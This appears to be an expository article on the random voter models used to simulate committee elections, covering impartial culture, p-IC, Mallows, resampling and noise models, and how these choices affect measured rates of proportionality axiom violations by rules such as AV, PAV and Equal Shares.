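# Random models of voter preferences for simulating committee elections

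## What is simulated: ballots, committees, rules and axioms

In a committee election, voters submit ballots about a list of candidates, and a voting rule uses the ballots to choose a committee of fixed size. The committee may be a parliament, a faculty council, the finalists of a competition or the set of movies an airline offers on its planes. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, have proposed many such rules and need elections on which to compare them. They usually generate these elections by computer, drawing each ballot at random from a probability model of the electorate, then apply the rules and repeat the process hundreds or thousands of times. The results depend on the model as well as the rules, and the models in use describe very different voters. By convention, n is the number of voters, m the number of candidates and k the number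 of seats on the committee.

### Rankings and approvals

On a ranking ballot, the voter orders the candidates from most to least preferred. On an approval ballot, the voter marks the acceptable candidates without ordering them. Lackner and Skowron (2020), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, count low effort among the main attractions of approval ballots, which scientific societies use in their elections and cities use in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of the municipal budget. However, an approval ballot does not distinguish a candidate the voter opposes from one the voter feels neutral about, and it gives the voter no way to indicate that two candidates would work well together. In simulations, some experimenters derive approval ballots from rankings by drawing the rankings at random and letting each voter approve the top few candidates.

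### The rules

With approval ballots, the obvious rule is multiwinner Approval Voting (AV), which elects the k candidates with the most approvals. This rule is called Bloc when every voter must approve exactly k candidates. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers uses AV, according to Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*.

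AV belongs to a family that the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele described in 1895. Take a committee, and let r be the number of its members that a given voter approves. The voter contributes

w(1) + w(2) + … + w(r)

to the committee's score, and the rule elects the committee with the highest total over all voters. Everything depends on the weights. If every weight is 1, each voter contributes r and the rule is AV. If w(1) = 1 and all later weights are 0, a voter counts once as soon as one approved candidate has a seat. That rule is Chamberlin–Courant (CC), which elects the committee that gives the most voters at least one approved member. Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) lies between them, with w(i) = 1/i, so that a voter with r approved members contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r and each further member adds less than the one before.

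AV can elect a different committee from PAV and CC. In one example, nine voters elect three of the four candidates a, b, c and d. Six voters approve a, b and c, and the other three approve only d. AV elects {a, b, c}, since each of these candidates has six approvals and d has three. This leaves three voters with no approved candidate on the committee. Under PAV, {a, b, c} scores 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11. Replacing c with d raises the score to 6 × (1 + 1/2) + 3 × 1 = 12, so PAV elects d and two of a, b and c. CC does the same, because such a committee includes an approved candidate for all nine voters, compared with six for {a, b, c}.

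Finding the winning committee under PAV or CC is NP-hard, so it can take too long on large elections. Thiele proposed a shortcut, sequential PAV, which fills the seats one at a time, always adding the candidate who raises the PAV score the most. In the nine-voter example, it might take candidate a first (6 points), after which b and d would each add 3. It would then take b and d, in either order.

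In two more rules, voters buy seats for candidates with imaginary money. Under sequential Phragmén, which the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén devised in the 1890s, every voter starts with nothing and earns money at the same constant rate, and a seat costs 1. As soon as a candidate's supporters together hold 1, they buy that candidate a seat and their balances drop to zero. The Method of Equal Shares instead gives each voter k/n at the start. In each round, it elects the candidate whose supporters can cover the price of 1 with the lowest charge per voter, and supporters who can't afford the charge pay whatever they have left. If seats remain when no other candidate's supporters can cover the price, sequential Phragmén can fill them. In the nine-voter election, the Method of Equal Shares gives each voter 1/3. The six voters spend all their money on two of their candidates, paying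 1/6 each per candidate, and the three spend all of theirs on d.

Minimax Approval Voting treats each approval ballot as the exact committee the voter wants. It measures the distance between a committee and a ballot by counting the candidates on which they differ (the Hamming distance), and it elects the committee whose largest distance to any ballot is smallest. A single voter with an unusual ballot can therefore decide the outcome.

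For ranking ballots the simplest rule is the single non-transferable vote (SNTV), which elects the k candidates with the most first places. Under k-Borda a candidate receives m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on down to 0 for last place, and the k candidates with the highest totals win. The single transferable vote (STV) sets a quota of first places, typically just above n/(k+1). A candidate who reaches the quota wins a seat, and their surplus votes pass to the next candidate on those ballots. If nobody reaches it, the candidate with the fewest first places is eliminated and their votes are transferred in the same way. Scotland elects its local councillors by STV. Bloc and CC also have ranking versions. Under Bloc each voter gives one point to each of their top k candidates, and under CC each voter typically adds to a committee's score the Borda points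 of their highest-ranked member.

### The axioms

In this field, an axiom is a property that a rule must have on every possible set of ballots. The most important axioms for committee elections specify when a group of voters is large and united enough to deserve seats. With n voters and k seats, each seat corresponds to n/k voters. A group is ℓ-cohesive if it has at least ℓ·n/k voters and they all approve at least ℓ candidates in common. In the nine-voter election, n/k is 3, so the three supporters of d form a 1-cohesive group and the other six form a 2-cohesive one.

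Aziz and colleagues introduced justified representation (JR), which requires that in every 1-cohesive group at least one voter approves a member of the committee. AV's committee {a, b, c} violates JR because none of the three supporters of d approves any of its members. This example is a threefold copy of the election they used to prove that AV fails JR for three seats. They give a similar election for every larger number of seats.

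The requirement covers only one voter in the group because no rule can guarantee every voter in it an approved member. Lackner and Skowron give an election with twelve voters, three seats and four candidates. Each candidate has two supporters who approve nobody else, and the remaining four voters approve {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d} and {d, a}. Each candidate thus has four supporters, exactly enough for one seat, so satisfying all of them would take four seats.

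JR is weak because it never entitles a group to more than one representative. Suppose 98 of 100 voters approve a and b, one approves c, one approves d, and there are three seats. CC elects c, d and either a or b. This satisfies JR, though 98 percent of the voters approve only one of the three members. Two stronger axioms can require more. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that, for every ℓ, every ℓ-cohesive group has at least one voter who approves ℓ or more committee members. Proportional justified representation (PJR), from Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues (2016), in *Proportional Justified Representation*, requires only that the group's voters together approve at least ℓ members.

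An election from the same paper has a committee that satisfies PJR but not EJR. Eight voters fill four seats. Voters 1 to 4 approve one candidate each, c1 to c4 respectively. Voters 5 to 8 also approve c1 to c4 respectively, and all of them approve c5 and c6. The committee {c1, c2, c3, c4} gives every voter one approved member. Voters 5 to 8 form a 2-cohesive group. Together they approve all four members, so PJR holds, but none of them individually approves two, so EJR fails.

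Priceability is a test for any committee, based on the money used in the Phragmén-type rules. A committee is priceable if every voter can be given the same budget and the money can be spent so that voters pay only for candidates they approve, each member receives exactly 1, losing candidates receive nothing, and the supporters of any losing candidate have at most 1 left over in total. In the nine-voter election, {a, b, d} is priceable with a budget of 1/3 per voter. The committee {a, b, c} is not, because six voters would have to pay 3 in total, which requires a budget of at least 1/2 each, and the supporters of d would then have at least 1.5 unspent. Priceability implies PJR but not EJR. In the eight-voter election, {c1, c2, c3, c4} fails EJR but is priceable, since a budget of 1/2 per voter pays for it exactly.

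EJR does not imply priceability either. Lackner and Skowron illustrate this with six voters and twelve seats, so each voter's proportional share is two seats. Voters 1 to 3 all approve c1, c2 and c3, and each also approves one candidate no one else does. Voters 4 to 6 approve three candidates each, with no overlap. PAV, which always satisfies EJR, elects the three shared candidates and all nine candidates approved by voters 4 to 6, so everyone has three approved members. Sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares elect six candidates for each half of the electorate, which gives voters 1 to 3 four approved members each and voters 4 to 6 two each. Which result is fairer depends on whether proportionality should concern voters' satisfaction, as under PAV, or the share of the committee they control, as under the other two rules.

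The core is the strongest of these conditions. A committee is in the core if there is no group of voters S and set of candidates T such that S has at least n/k voters per candidate in T and every voter in S approves more candidates in T than in the committee. PAV's committee above is not in the core, because voters 1 to 3 are entitled to six seats by their number, and the six candidates they approve would give each of them four approved members instead of three.

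*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proves that every election has a committee in the core, which had been an open question for years. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem. The proof comes with a new rule that always finds such a committee, which none of the older rules defined above does.

The core implies EJR, EJR implies PJR, and PJR implies JR. Priceability joins the chain at PJR. The rules for approval ballots offer the following guarantees, most of which Lackner and Skowron collect:

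| Rule | JR | PJR | EJR | Priceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | no | no | no | no |
| CC | yes | no | no | no |
| PAV | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sequential PAV | only for k ≤ 5 | no | no | no |
| Sequential Phragmén | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Equal Shares | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimax Approval Voting | no | no | no | no |

*An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Dong and Peters, 2026) reports the criticism that large groups seldom agree on several candidates, in both synthetic and real ballots, so PJR and EJR often require little. The newer variants PJR+ and EJR+ give a group of ℓ·n/k voters the same guarantees that PJR and EJR give an ℓ-cohesive group, but the voters need to agree on only one candidate, provided that candidate was not elected. Both PAV and Equal Shares satisfy EJR+.

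### From guarantees to frequencies

A "no" in the table means that the rule violates the axiom in at least one possible election. It doesn't show how often this happens. For example, Aziz and colleagues showed that sequential PAV fails JR by constructing an election by hand with 1,199 voters, eleven candidates and ten seats. In it, a block of 120 voters approves only one candidate. Since n/k is 119.9, JR requires that candidate to be elected. The candidate scores 120, but seven others each score 120.5 when they are chosen, and they take the last seven seats.

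Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues then found that this failure can occur with six seats but not with five or fewer. They treated the share of voters who cast each possible ballot as an unknown and used linear programming, a standard optimization method, to make the winning candidates' scores as high as possible in every round. With six seats, each winner can score 0.204 times the number of voters. If a block one fifth the size of that electorate is added, and its voters approve only one new candidate, the block makes up a sixth of the enlarged electorate and so deserves one of the six seats. But its candidate scores only 0.2 times the original number of voters and is never elected. This does not establish whether real voters would ever cast such ballots.

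Faliszewski, Lackner and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections*, illustrate the general point with an extreme case from a neighboring part of voting theory. A conjecture there stood for more than twenty years until a counterexample with 10^136 candidates refuted it (a far smaller one followed). They add that axioms rarely help to establish that two rules are alike, which matters when replacing a slow rule with a fast one. Simulation addresses both problems. The experimenter generates many elections, computes each rule's committee, and counts how often it violates the axiom or measures how far it is from another rule's committee. Some experiments combine several axioms into one figure, the axiom violation rate, which is the share of simulated elections in which the rule's committee violates an axiom, averaged over the chosen axioms.

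Such a count depends on where the elections come from. Researchers call the probability distribution from which they draw a simulated election's ballots a statistical culture, or simply a model. The choice of model determines how often the ballots in the nine-voter election, on which AV fails, turn up. If every voter tosses a fair coin for each of the four candidates, there are 16 equally likely ballots per voter, and exactly these nine ballots turn up, in some order, about once in 800 million elections. If instead every voter belongs to the {a, b, c} camp with probability 2/3 and to the {d} camp with probability 1/3, they turn up in 27 percent of elections.

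Researchers have not agreed on a model for generating approval elections. In *How to Sample Approval Elections?*, Szufa, Faliszewski and colleagues (2022) list several models used in recent experiments, including one in which each voter approves each candidate independently at random and one that places voters and candidates as points in space. They also observe that papers using the same model often set its parameters differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

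Each statistical culture therefore raises two questions. The first is whether its ballots share measurable features with ballots that people have actually cast. The second is whether switching to it from another model would make a rule elect different committees or violate its axioms more often. The answer to the first does not determine the answer to the second, because a model whose ballots look nothing like real ones can still rank the rules in the same order as real ballots would, and two models that fit real data about equally well can give different results for the same rule.

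## Impartial culture: every ballot drawn at random

Impartial culture (IC) is the simplest statistical culture. For ranking ballots, each voter independently gets one of the m! possible rankings of the m candidates, each with probability 1/m!. The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud used the model in 1952 to calculate how often majority preferences form a cycle, and it has been the most common choice since. In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) surveyed 163 papers from three AI conference series. Of the 130 papers that used rankings, 54.6 percent drew ballots from IC, and 16.2 percent used only IC.

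### Rankings and majority cycles

Guilbaud was studying Condorcet's paradox. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates ABC, another BCA and another CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majorities form a cycle and no candidate beats both of the others. With three voters under IC there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of ballots, and 12 of them produce a cycle, or 5.6 percent. With 101 voters the figure is 8.7 percent, and as the electorate grows it approaches

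1/4 − (3/(2π)) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877.

The formula comes from the three majority margins, A over B, B over C and C over A. In a large electorate each margin is approximately normal with mean zero, and a cycle occurs when all three have the same sign. If the margins were independent, that would happen in two of eight cases, which gives the 1/4. But because no voter's ranking is a cycle, only two of the six rankings, ABC and CBA, have "A over B" and "B over C" both true or both false. Any two margins therefore have a correlation of −1/3, which lowers the chance of a cycle to 8.8 percent. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) shows that under IC, the probability that a given candidate beats all the others differs from its limit by a term of order 1/√n, and the coefficient of that term depends only on whether n is odd or even.

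Under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), only the number of voters holding each ranking matters, and every possible list of these counts is equally likely. *Condorcet's paradox and anonymous preference profiles* (Gehrlein and Fishburn, 1976) is an early source. Three voters and three candidates allow 56 lists, two of which are cyclic, so the chance of a cycle is 3.6 percent, compared with 5.6 percent under IC. Under IC, a list is more likely if its ballots can be assigned to voters in more ways. Three voters can all hold ABC in one way, but they can hold ABC, BCA and CAB between them in six ways. IAC gives both lists the same probability, so all three voters agree in 10.7 percent of elections under IAC and in 2.8 percent under IC.

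Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, explain the difference between impartial culture (IC) and impartial anonymous culture (IAC) with an urn that holds one ball for each ranking. Under IC, each voter draws a ball, adopts its ranking and puts it back. Under IAC, each voter also adds another ball with the same ranking, so later voters are more likely to draw the rankings of earlier ones. With three candidates, the second voter agrees with the first with probability 1/6 under IC and 2/7 under IAC. With ten candidates, the urn starts with 3.6 million balls, so one more hardly changes the probabilities. This fits Boehmer and colleagues' observation that the two models are very similar unless there are very few candidates.

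With three candidates, the chance of a cycle remains different under IC and IAC however many voters there are. Under IAC it approaches 1/16, or 6.25 percent, as the electorate grows. Gehrlein and Lepelley note that IAC is equivalent to first choosing a population, with every division among the six rankings equally likely, and then having each voter draw a ranking from it. A large electorate reproduces the shares in its population, so 1/16 is the proportion of possible populations whose majorities are cyclic. Most possible populations are far from a tie, and the share that prefers A to B has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Under IC the population is always exactly tied, so cycles come entirely from small random departures from the tie. With a million voters, the standard deviation of the same share is only 0.05 points.

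### Approvals: p-IC

For approval ballots, the usual version of IC is p-IC, in which each voter approves each candidate independently with probability p. A ballot that approves a of the m candidates has probability p^a · (1 − p)^(m−a). At p = 1/2 all 2^m ballots are equally likely, which matches IC for rankings, but the average voter approves half the candidates. Boehmer and colleagues found p-IC or a close variant in 31 percent of the 35 papers that used approval ballots, more often with small values of p such as 0.1 or 0.15.

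With 100 candidates and p = 0.1, a voter approves ten candidates on average, and two voters share one approved candidate on average. With ten candidates and the same p, about 35 percent of voters approve nobody.

Since every candidate has the same p, chance alone decides who wins. With 1,000 voters, 100 candidates, ten seats and p = 0.1, each candidate's approval score has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5. AV elects the ten candidates with the highest scores, which are around 112 or more. The tenth and eleventh scores differ by about half an approval on average and tie in roughly half of all elections, so the program's tie-breaking method often decides who gets the last seat. If the experimenter draws new ballots, on average one of the ten winners wins again. With 100,000 voters, the mean rises to 10,000 and the standard deviation to 95, but the winners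 are just as arbitrary.

Some experiments modify p-IC by fixing the ballot length and making every set of that size equally likely, or by first drawing a length, for example between two and five, and then a set of that size. Both changes remove empty ballots, but if every voter approves ten of 100 candidates, each approval score has the same mean and standard deviation as under p-IC with p = 0.1. Other experiments give each voter their own approval probability, so some voters tend to approve more candidates than others.

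A bigger change is to give each candidate their own approval probability. Xia (2025), in *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting*, analyzed this model for Thiele's rules, including AV, PAV and CC, with a fixed number of candidates, k seats and a growing number of voters. If the kth highest probability is above the next one, all these rules elect the k most popular candidates with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. If the probabilities are all equal, as in p-IC, any two of the rules with genuinely different weights elect the same committee with a probability that stays away from both 0 and 1, no matter how many voters there are. With many voters, AV and PAV would thus almost always elect the same committee in the first case, but often different ones under p-IC because of sampling noise.

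### Why almost any committee satisfies the axioms

Since p-IC has no groups of like-minded voters, an axiom that protects such groups has little to act on. JR allows an exact calculation, which Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, carried out. Fix any committee of k candidates and any candidate c outside it. The committee violates JR exactly when, for some such c, at least n/k voters approve c and none of the committee's members. Under p-IC, a voter approves c with probability p and rejects each of the k members with probability 1 − p, so the share of such voters in a large electorate is close to

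p(1 − p)^k.

The committee is safe if this share is below 1/k. To find the worst case, differentiate with respect to p, which gives (1 − p)^(k−1) · (1 − (k + 1)p). This is zero at p = 1/(k + 1), where the share reaches its maximum,

(1/(k + 1)) · (k/(k + 1))^k.

The first factor is below 1/k and the second is below 1, so no value of p brings the share up to 1/k. The maximum share multiplied by k equals (k/(k + 1))^(k+1), which is always below 1/e, or about 0.37, so the group without a representative is at most 37 percent of the size that JR protects. With ten seats and 1,000 voters, the share is largest at p = 1/11, where about 35 voters approve c but no committee member, with a standard deviation of about 6. A JR violation would require 100 such voters.

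So with m and k fixed and many voters, any committee, including one chosen at random, satisfies JR in almost every election. Elkind and colleagues proved that half a committee is enough, because the same calculation for a group of s candidates gives p(1 − p)^s, which is below 1/k for every p once s is at least k/2. With ten seats, even four candidates, however they are chosen, represent every group that JR protects. To test the theory, the researchers drew 1,000 elections with 5,000 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats for each of many values of p, and checked one random group of each size from one to four. For groups of one and two, the share that passed fell and rose again sharply at the predicted values of p. The match was slightly looser for groups of three, as the theory predicts when p(1 − p)^3 stays so near 1/k.

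Stronger axioms are no better at separating rules. Xia proved that under p-IC, the probability that all committees satisfy EJR+ and are in the core approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of voters n grows. The argument for EJR+ uses symmetry. If ballots occurred in exactly their expected proportions, committees would differ only in the names of their members. Since every election has at least one committee that satisfies EJR+, all committees would then satisfy it. They would do so with some slack, and sampling noise is less and less likely to exceed that slack as n grows.

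AV is protected here because voters approve candidates independently, and the candidates need not be equally popular. If each candidate has a separate approval probability, a badly chosen committee can violate JR. For example, if half the voters approve an outsider and 1 percent approve each of ten members, about 45 percent of the voters approve the outsider and no member. But AV elects the most popular candidates, and Xia proved that all of Thiele's rules still choose committees in the core in almost every large election. AV's failures require correlated approvals. In the nine-voter example, the supporters of d approve nobody else, whereas under independence they would approve a, b and c as often as other voters do.

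Changing how ballot lengths are set doesn't help either. If every voter approves exactly ten of 100 candidates, the share who approve a given candidate outside a ten-member committee and none of its members is 3.7 percent, compared with 3.5 percent under p-IC with p = 0.1. If each voter has their own approval probability p, the share is an average of values of p(1 − p)^k, so it cannot exceed the maximum above.

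Average justified representation (AJR) is difficult to satisfy under p-IC. It requires the voters in every ℓ-cohesive group to approve at least ℓ committee members on average, and in some elections no committee achieves this. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood of the Existence of Average Justified Representation*, proved that with three or more seats there is a band of values of p, starting at 1/k, in which almost no large election has an AJR committee. Outside the band, almost every large election has one. With ten seats, the band runs from 0.1 to about 0.19, which includes the popular setting p = 0.15. AJR does not help rank the rules inside the band either, because every rule almost always fails it there. In one of the paper's cases, with ten candidates, four seats and p = 1/3, almost every committee is in the core and none satisfies AJR.

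These results concern large electorates, but many simulations use small ones. Boehmer and colleagues report that elections with 100 voters and 100 candidates are especially common in experiments on committee rules. With ten seats, JR then protects groups of as few as ten voters. At p = 0.1, an average of about 3.5 voters approve a given outsider and no committee member. But there are 90 outsiders, and if the committee is chosen at random, the chance that at least one outsider has ten such voters is about one in five. AV does better than random choice because its winners have more supporters and the outsiders fewer. JR violations can therefore occur under p-IC in an experiment of this size, but they come from coincidences among independent voters and nearly disappear with 1,000 voters.

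### Whether IC is a useful baseline

IC is not a realistic description of voters, because its electorate has no shared opinions, no parties and no candidate whom people generally like. In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) showed how much the classic results on cycles depend on these assumptions. They proved that with three candidates, if the population's majorities are not already cyclic, the chance of a cycle can stay above zero as the electorate grows only when the population is exactly tied on all three pairs. Among all such populations, including those in which some voters are indifferent between candidates, IC gives the highest chance of a cycle. They conjectured that the same is true for any number of candidates.

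Even a slight shared preference among voters makes cycles rare in large electorates. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) describes the perturbed culture, a model from 1967 in which each voter holds one fixed ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking at random. If θ is 1 percent and there are a million voters, the top candidate in the fixed ranking leads each rival by about 10,000 votes, and chance moves that lead by only about 1,000. For any θ above zero, the probability that no candidate beats all the others tends to 0 as the electorate grows. Cycles were also rare in 883 three-candidate elections extracted from real ranked ballots of Britain's Electoral Reform Society, occurring in 0.7 percent of them, compared with the 8.8 percent expected under IC for large electorates.

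Tsetlin and colleagues also warn that a lower chance of a cycle than under IC is not evidence of a more realistic model. When other researchers allowed voters to rank candidates as equal, the chance of a cycle with about a million voters fell from 8.8 to 5.6 percent, and they credited the drop to their model's greater realism. But any change to IC that does not build in a cycle lowers the chance in large electorates, whether or not the change is realistic.

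A related objection is that IC provides no correct outcome against which to judge a voting rule. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, by Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman, studies how likely a procedure applied to a sample of voters is to match the majority preferences of the population they were drawn from. Under IC that population is tied on every pair of candidates, so it has no majority preference to match.

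Gehrlein and Lepelley reply that IC and IAC were never meant to be realistic. Because no candidate has an advantage, the margins between candidates tend to be small, which makes cycles more likely. These models therefore exaggerate the chance of a cycle, and a paradox that is uncommon even under them should be rarer still in actual elections. The theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues supports this reasoning for cycles in large electorates. An example in the same paper shows that the theorem does not extend to every finite electorate. In this example, slightly more than half the population ranks the candidates ABC, and the rest are divided equally between CAB and BCA. About three quarters of the population prefer A to B, and about three quarters prefer B to C, but only slightly more than half prefer A to C. For any fixed number of voters, that last majority can be made so small that C beats A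 almost half the time, and then nearly half of all elections are cyclic.

The reasoning fails more seriously for committee elections, because violations of proportionality are far rarer under p-IC than they can be elsewhere. If the {a, b, c} and {d} camps of the nine-voter example split a large electorate 60 to 40, AV almost always violates JR, while under p-IC it almost never does. We therefore cannot infer from a low rate of JR violations on p-IC ballots how often a rule would violate JR with real voters. The p-IC rate is at best a lower bound, and with many voters it is close to zero for every rule.

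The practical case for IC is stronger for rankings than for approvals. Boehmer and colleagues point out that IC has no parameters, so all experiments using it with the same numbers of voters and candidates draw from the same distribution. They largely accept it as a common yardstick but strongly encourage experimenters to use other models alongside it. This advantage shrinks with approval ballots because the experimenter must choose p, which can change the results. With ten seats, for example, p = 0.15 lies inside the band where AJR committees almost never exist, while p = 0.5 lies well outside it.

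Han and colleagues use p-IC as a neutral base case for theory. It is convenient because, as the proofs above show, independence reduces whether a committee satisfies JR to one function of p. It is also a useful stress test for software, since Szufa and colleagues found PAV slowest to compute on elections without structure. They treat p-IC as one end of a scale of agreement between voters and identical ballots as the other.

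## Voters who share a common ballot or split into blocs

Under impartial culture, voters agree only by chance. Real voters may agree because some candidates are stronger, because people copy one another, or because they support the same party. Several statistical cultures model one of these sources of agreement. The simplest have a single central ballot, from which each voter's ballot deviates at random.

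### A common ranking: the Mallows model

The best-known model of this kind is for rankings, and the statistician Colin Mallows proposed it in 1957. It relies on the swap distance, which is the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite order. The ranking BAC is one swap from ABC, and CBA is three swaps from it. A voter casts a given ranking at distance d from the central ranking with probability

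φ^d / [(1 + φ) · (1 + φ + φ²) · … · (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1))].

The dispersion parameter φ lies between 0 and 1, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ is 0, every voter casts the central ranking, and if φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely, as in IC. For example, if the central ranking is ABC and φ is 0.5, a voter casts ABC with probability 38 percent, BAC and ACB with 19 percent each, BCA and CAB with 9.5 percent each, and CBA with 4.8 percent.

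The Mallows model suits cases with a true order of merit that each ballot reflects imperfectly, such as judges scoring the same performances or a series of races among the same athletes. In the survey by Boehmer and colleagues, 28.5 percent of the papers with rankings used it, more than any other model except IC. Some experimenters also derive approval ballots from Mallows rankings.

A program can draw a Mallows ballot by adding the candidates one at a time in the order of the central ranking. Each new candidate goes at the bottom of the list with weight 1, one place higher with weight φ, two places higher with weight φ², and so on. With φ = 0.5, the third candidate ends up last with probability 4/7, in the middle with 2/7 and first with 1/7. Later candidates never change the order of earlier ones, so the chance that a voter reverses two candidates depends on φ and on how far apart the two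 are in the central ranking, but not on how many other candidates there are.

### Why a fixed φ means less disagreement among more candidates

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) explain in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* that this property causes trouble when an experimenter changes the number of candidates. With φ = 0.5, a voter reverses two neighbors in the central ranking with probability 1/3, but two candidates nine places apart with probability below 1 percent, so nearly all disagreement concerns candidates who are close together. Neighbors make up 9 of the 45 pairs among ten candidates but only 99 of the 4,950 pairs among 100, so with the same φ, voters disagree with the central ranking on a smaller share of pairs.

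The expected swap distance between a ballot and the central ranking is

m·φ/(1 − φ) − Σ i·φ^i/(1 − φ^i), with i running from 1 to m.

For φ = 0.5, the expected distance is 7.3 swaps with ten candidates and 97 with 100. Under IC it is m(m − 1)/4, or 22.5 and 2,475 swaps. The distance at φ = 0.5 is therefore 32 percent of the IC value with ten candidates and 4 percent with 100. For any fixed φ below 1, this percentage approaches zero as m grows.

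In the normalized Mallows model, the experimenter chooses a parameter called norm-φ, between 0 and 1, and the program searches for the φ at which the expected swap distance from the central ballot is norm-φ times m(m − 1)/4, where m is the number of candidates. For norm-φ = 0.32, φ is about 0.5 with ten candidates and 0.91 with 100.

Normalization keeps the overall level of disagreement constant as the number of candidates changes, but other properties still change. In the classic model with φ = 0.5, the top candidate of the central ranking gets about half of all first places, whether there are ten candidates or 100. If norm-φ stays at 0.32, that candidate's share falls from a half with ten candidates to about 9 percent with 100, because many of the added candidates are nearly as good. An added candidate behaves roughly like one of random quality in the normalized model, whereas in the classic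 model it is worse than all existing ones. The three researchers tested this interpretation by drawing rankings of 200 candidates and deleting candidates at random. In the normalized model, the highest number of first places for any candidate was almost the same as in elections drawn directly at the smaller size, but in the classic model the two procedures gave very different results.

Which version is better depends on how real rankings change with m. The researchers examined weekly rankings of American college football teams, monthly sets of daily Spotify charts, and Tour de France stage results, since all three vary widely in the number of items ranked. An estimate of normalized disagreement stayed about the same as that number changed, which fits the normalized model. Under the classic model, the estimated φ was about 0.6 for Spotify charts with 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 for charts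 with 160 songs, so an experimenter who estimated φ from the short charts and then simulated long ones would get far too much agreement. The evidence comes from sports and music rather than elections, and the researchers can imagine cases that suit the classic model better. For example, when websites extend their lists of the best smartphones, the added phones are probably worse than those already listed.

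Drawing φ uniformly at random is a common way to cover many degrees of agreement, but it has a similar flaw. With 100 candidates, every φ below 0.5 produces less than 4 percent of the disagreement under IC, so half of the simulated electorates are almost unanimous. This also affects comparisons between election sizes. If one method beats another at more values of φ with 20 candidates than with ten, it may work better with more candidates, or the ballots may just be more alike.

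### A common approval ballot: resampling and noise

For approval ballots, Szufa and colleagues introduced the resampling model, which has two parameters, p and φ. The model first draws a random central ballot that approves p·m of the m candidates, rounded down. Each voter starts with a copy of this ballot. For each candidate independently, the voter keeps the copied entry with probability 1 − φ and otherwise replaces it, approving the candidate with probability p. A voter therefore approves each candidate approved on the central ballot with probability (1 − φ) + φp, and any other candidate with probability φp.

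Suppose there are ten candidates, the central ballot approves two of them, p = 0.2 and φ = 0.5. Each of the two central candidates is then approved with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and each of the other eight with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A ballot contains 2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1 = 2 approvals on average, as many as the central ballot. This holds for every φ, because redrawing removes as many approvals on average as it adds. If φ is 0, all ballots are identical, and if φ is 1, the model is p-IC.

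The Hamming noise model is a closer analogue of Mallows. Its ballots have probability proportional to φ^d, where d is the Hamming distance from the central ballot. Since d adds up over candidates, each entry deviates from the central ballot independently, with probability φ/(1 + φ). In the example, the central candidates have approval probability 2/3 and the others 1/3, so the average ballot contains 2 × 2/3 + 8 × 1/3 = 4 approvals. Raising φ makes ballots longer as well as more varied:

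| φ | Resampling: central candidates | Resampling: others | Average approvals | Noise: central candidates | Noise: others | Average approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The effect is larger with more candidates. If there are 100 candidates and the central ballot has ten approvals, noise with φ = 0.1 raises the average ballot to 17 approvals, and noise with φ = 0.5 raises it to 37. An experimenter who compares rules at several values of φ therefore cannot tell whether a change comes from weaker agreement or from longer ballots.

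*Learning Real-Life Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for converting between the noise and resampling models. It treats both as special cases of the independent approval model, in which every candidate may have a separate approval probability. If p does not have to match the length of the central ballot, resampling covers every case with two probabilities, a higher one for the central candidates and a lower one for the rest. Under these formulas, noise with parameter φ is the same as resampling with p = 1/2 and redraw probability 2φ/(1 + φ). In the example, each voter redraws two thirds of the entries on average and decides each by a fair coin flip, which is why voters approve so many candidates outside the central ballot.

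Neither approval model needs the correction that the Mallows model does. Under resampling, the expected Hamming distance from the central ballot is 2mp(1 − p)φ, or 1.6 entries in the example. For any m, this is φ times the expected distance under p-IC.

The noise model fits best when there is a correct committee that voters try to identify. Under this interpretation, *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2020) proves that AV elects the committee most likely to be correct if each voter judges each candidate correctly with the same probability, above 1/2. A committee's likelihood falls as its total Hamming distance from the ballots grows. For a ballot with s approvals, r of them for committee members, the distance is k + s − 2r. Since k and s do not depend on which committee is chosen, the most likely committee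 is the one with the most approvals. The paper also finds that in broader classes of noise, where the probability of a ballot falls with some other measure of distance, AV recovers the correct committee more reliably than the other well-known rules, and CC is the least reliable.

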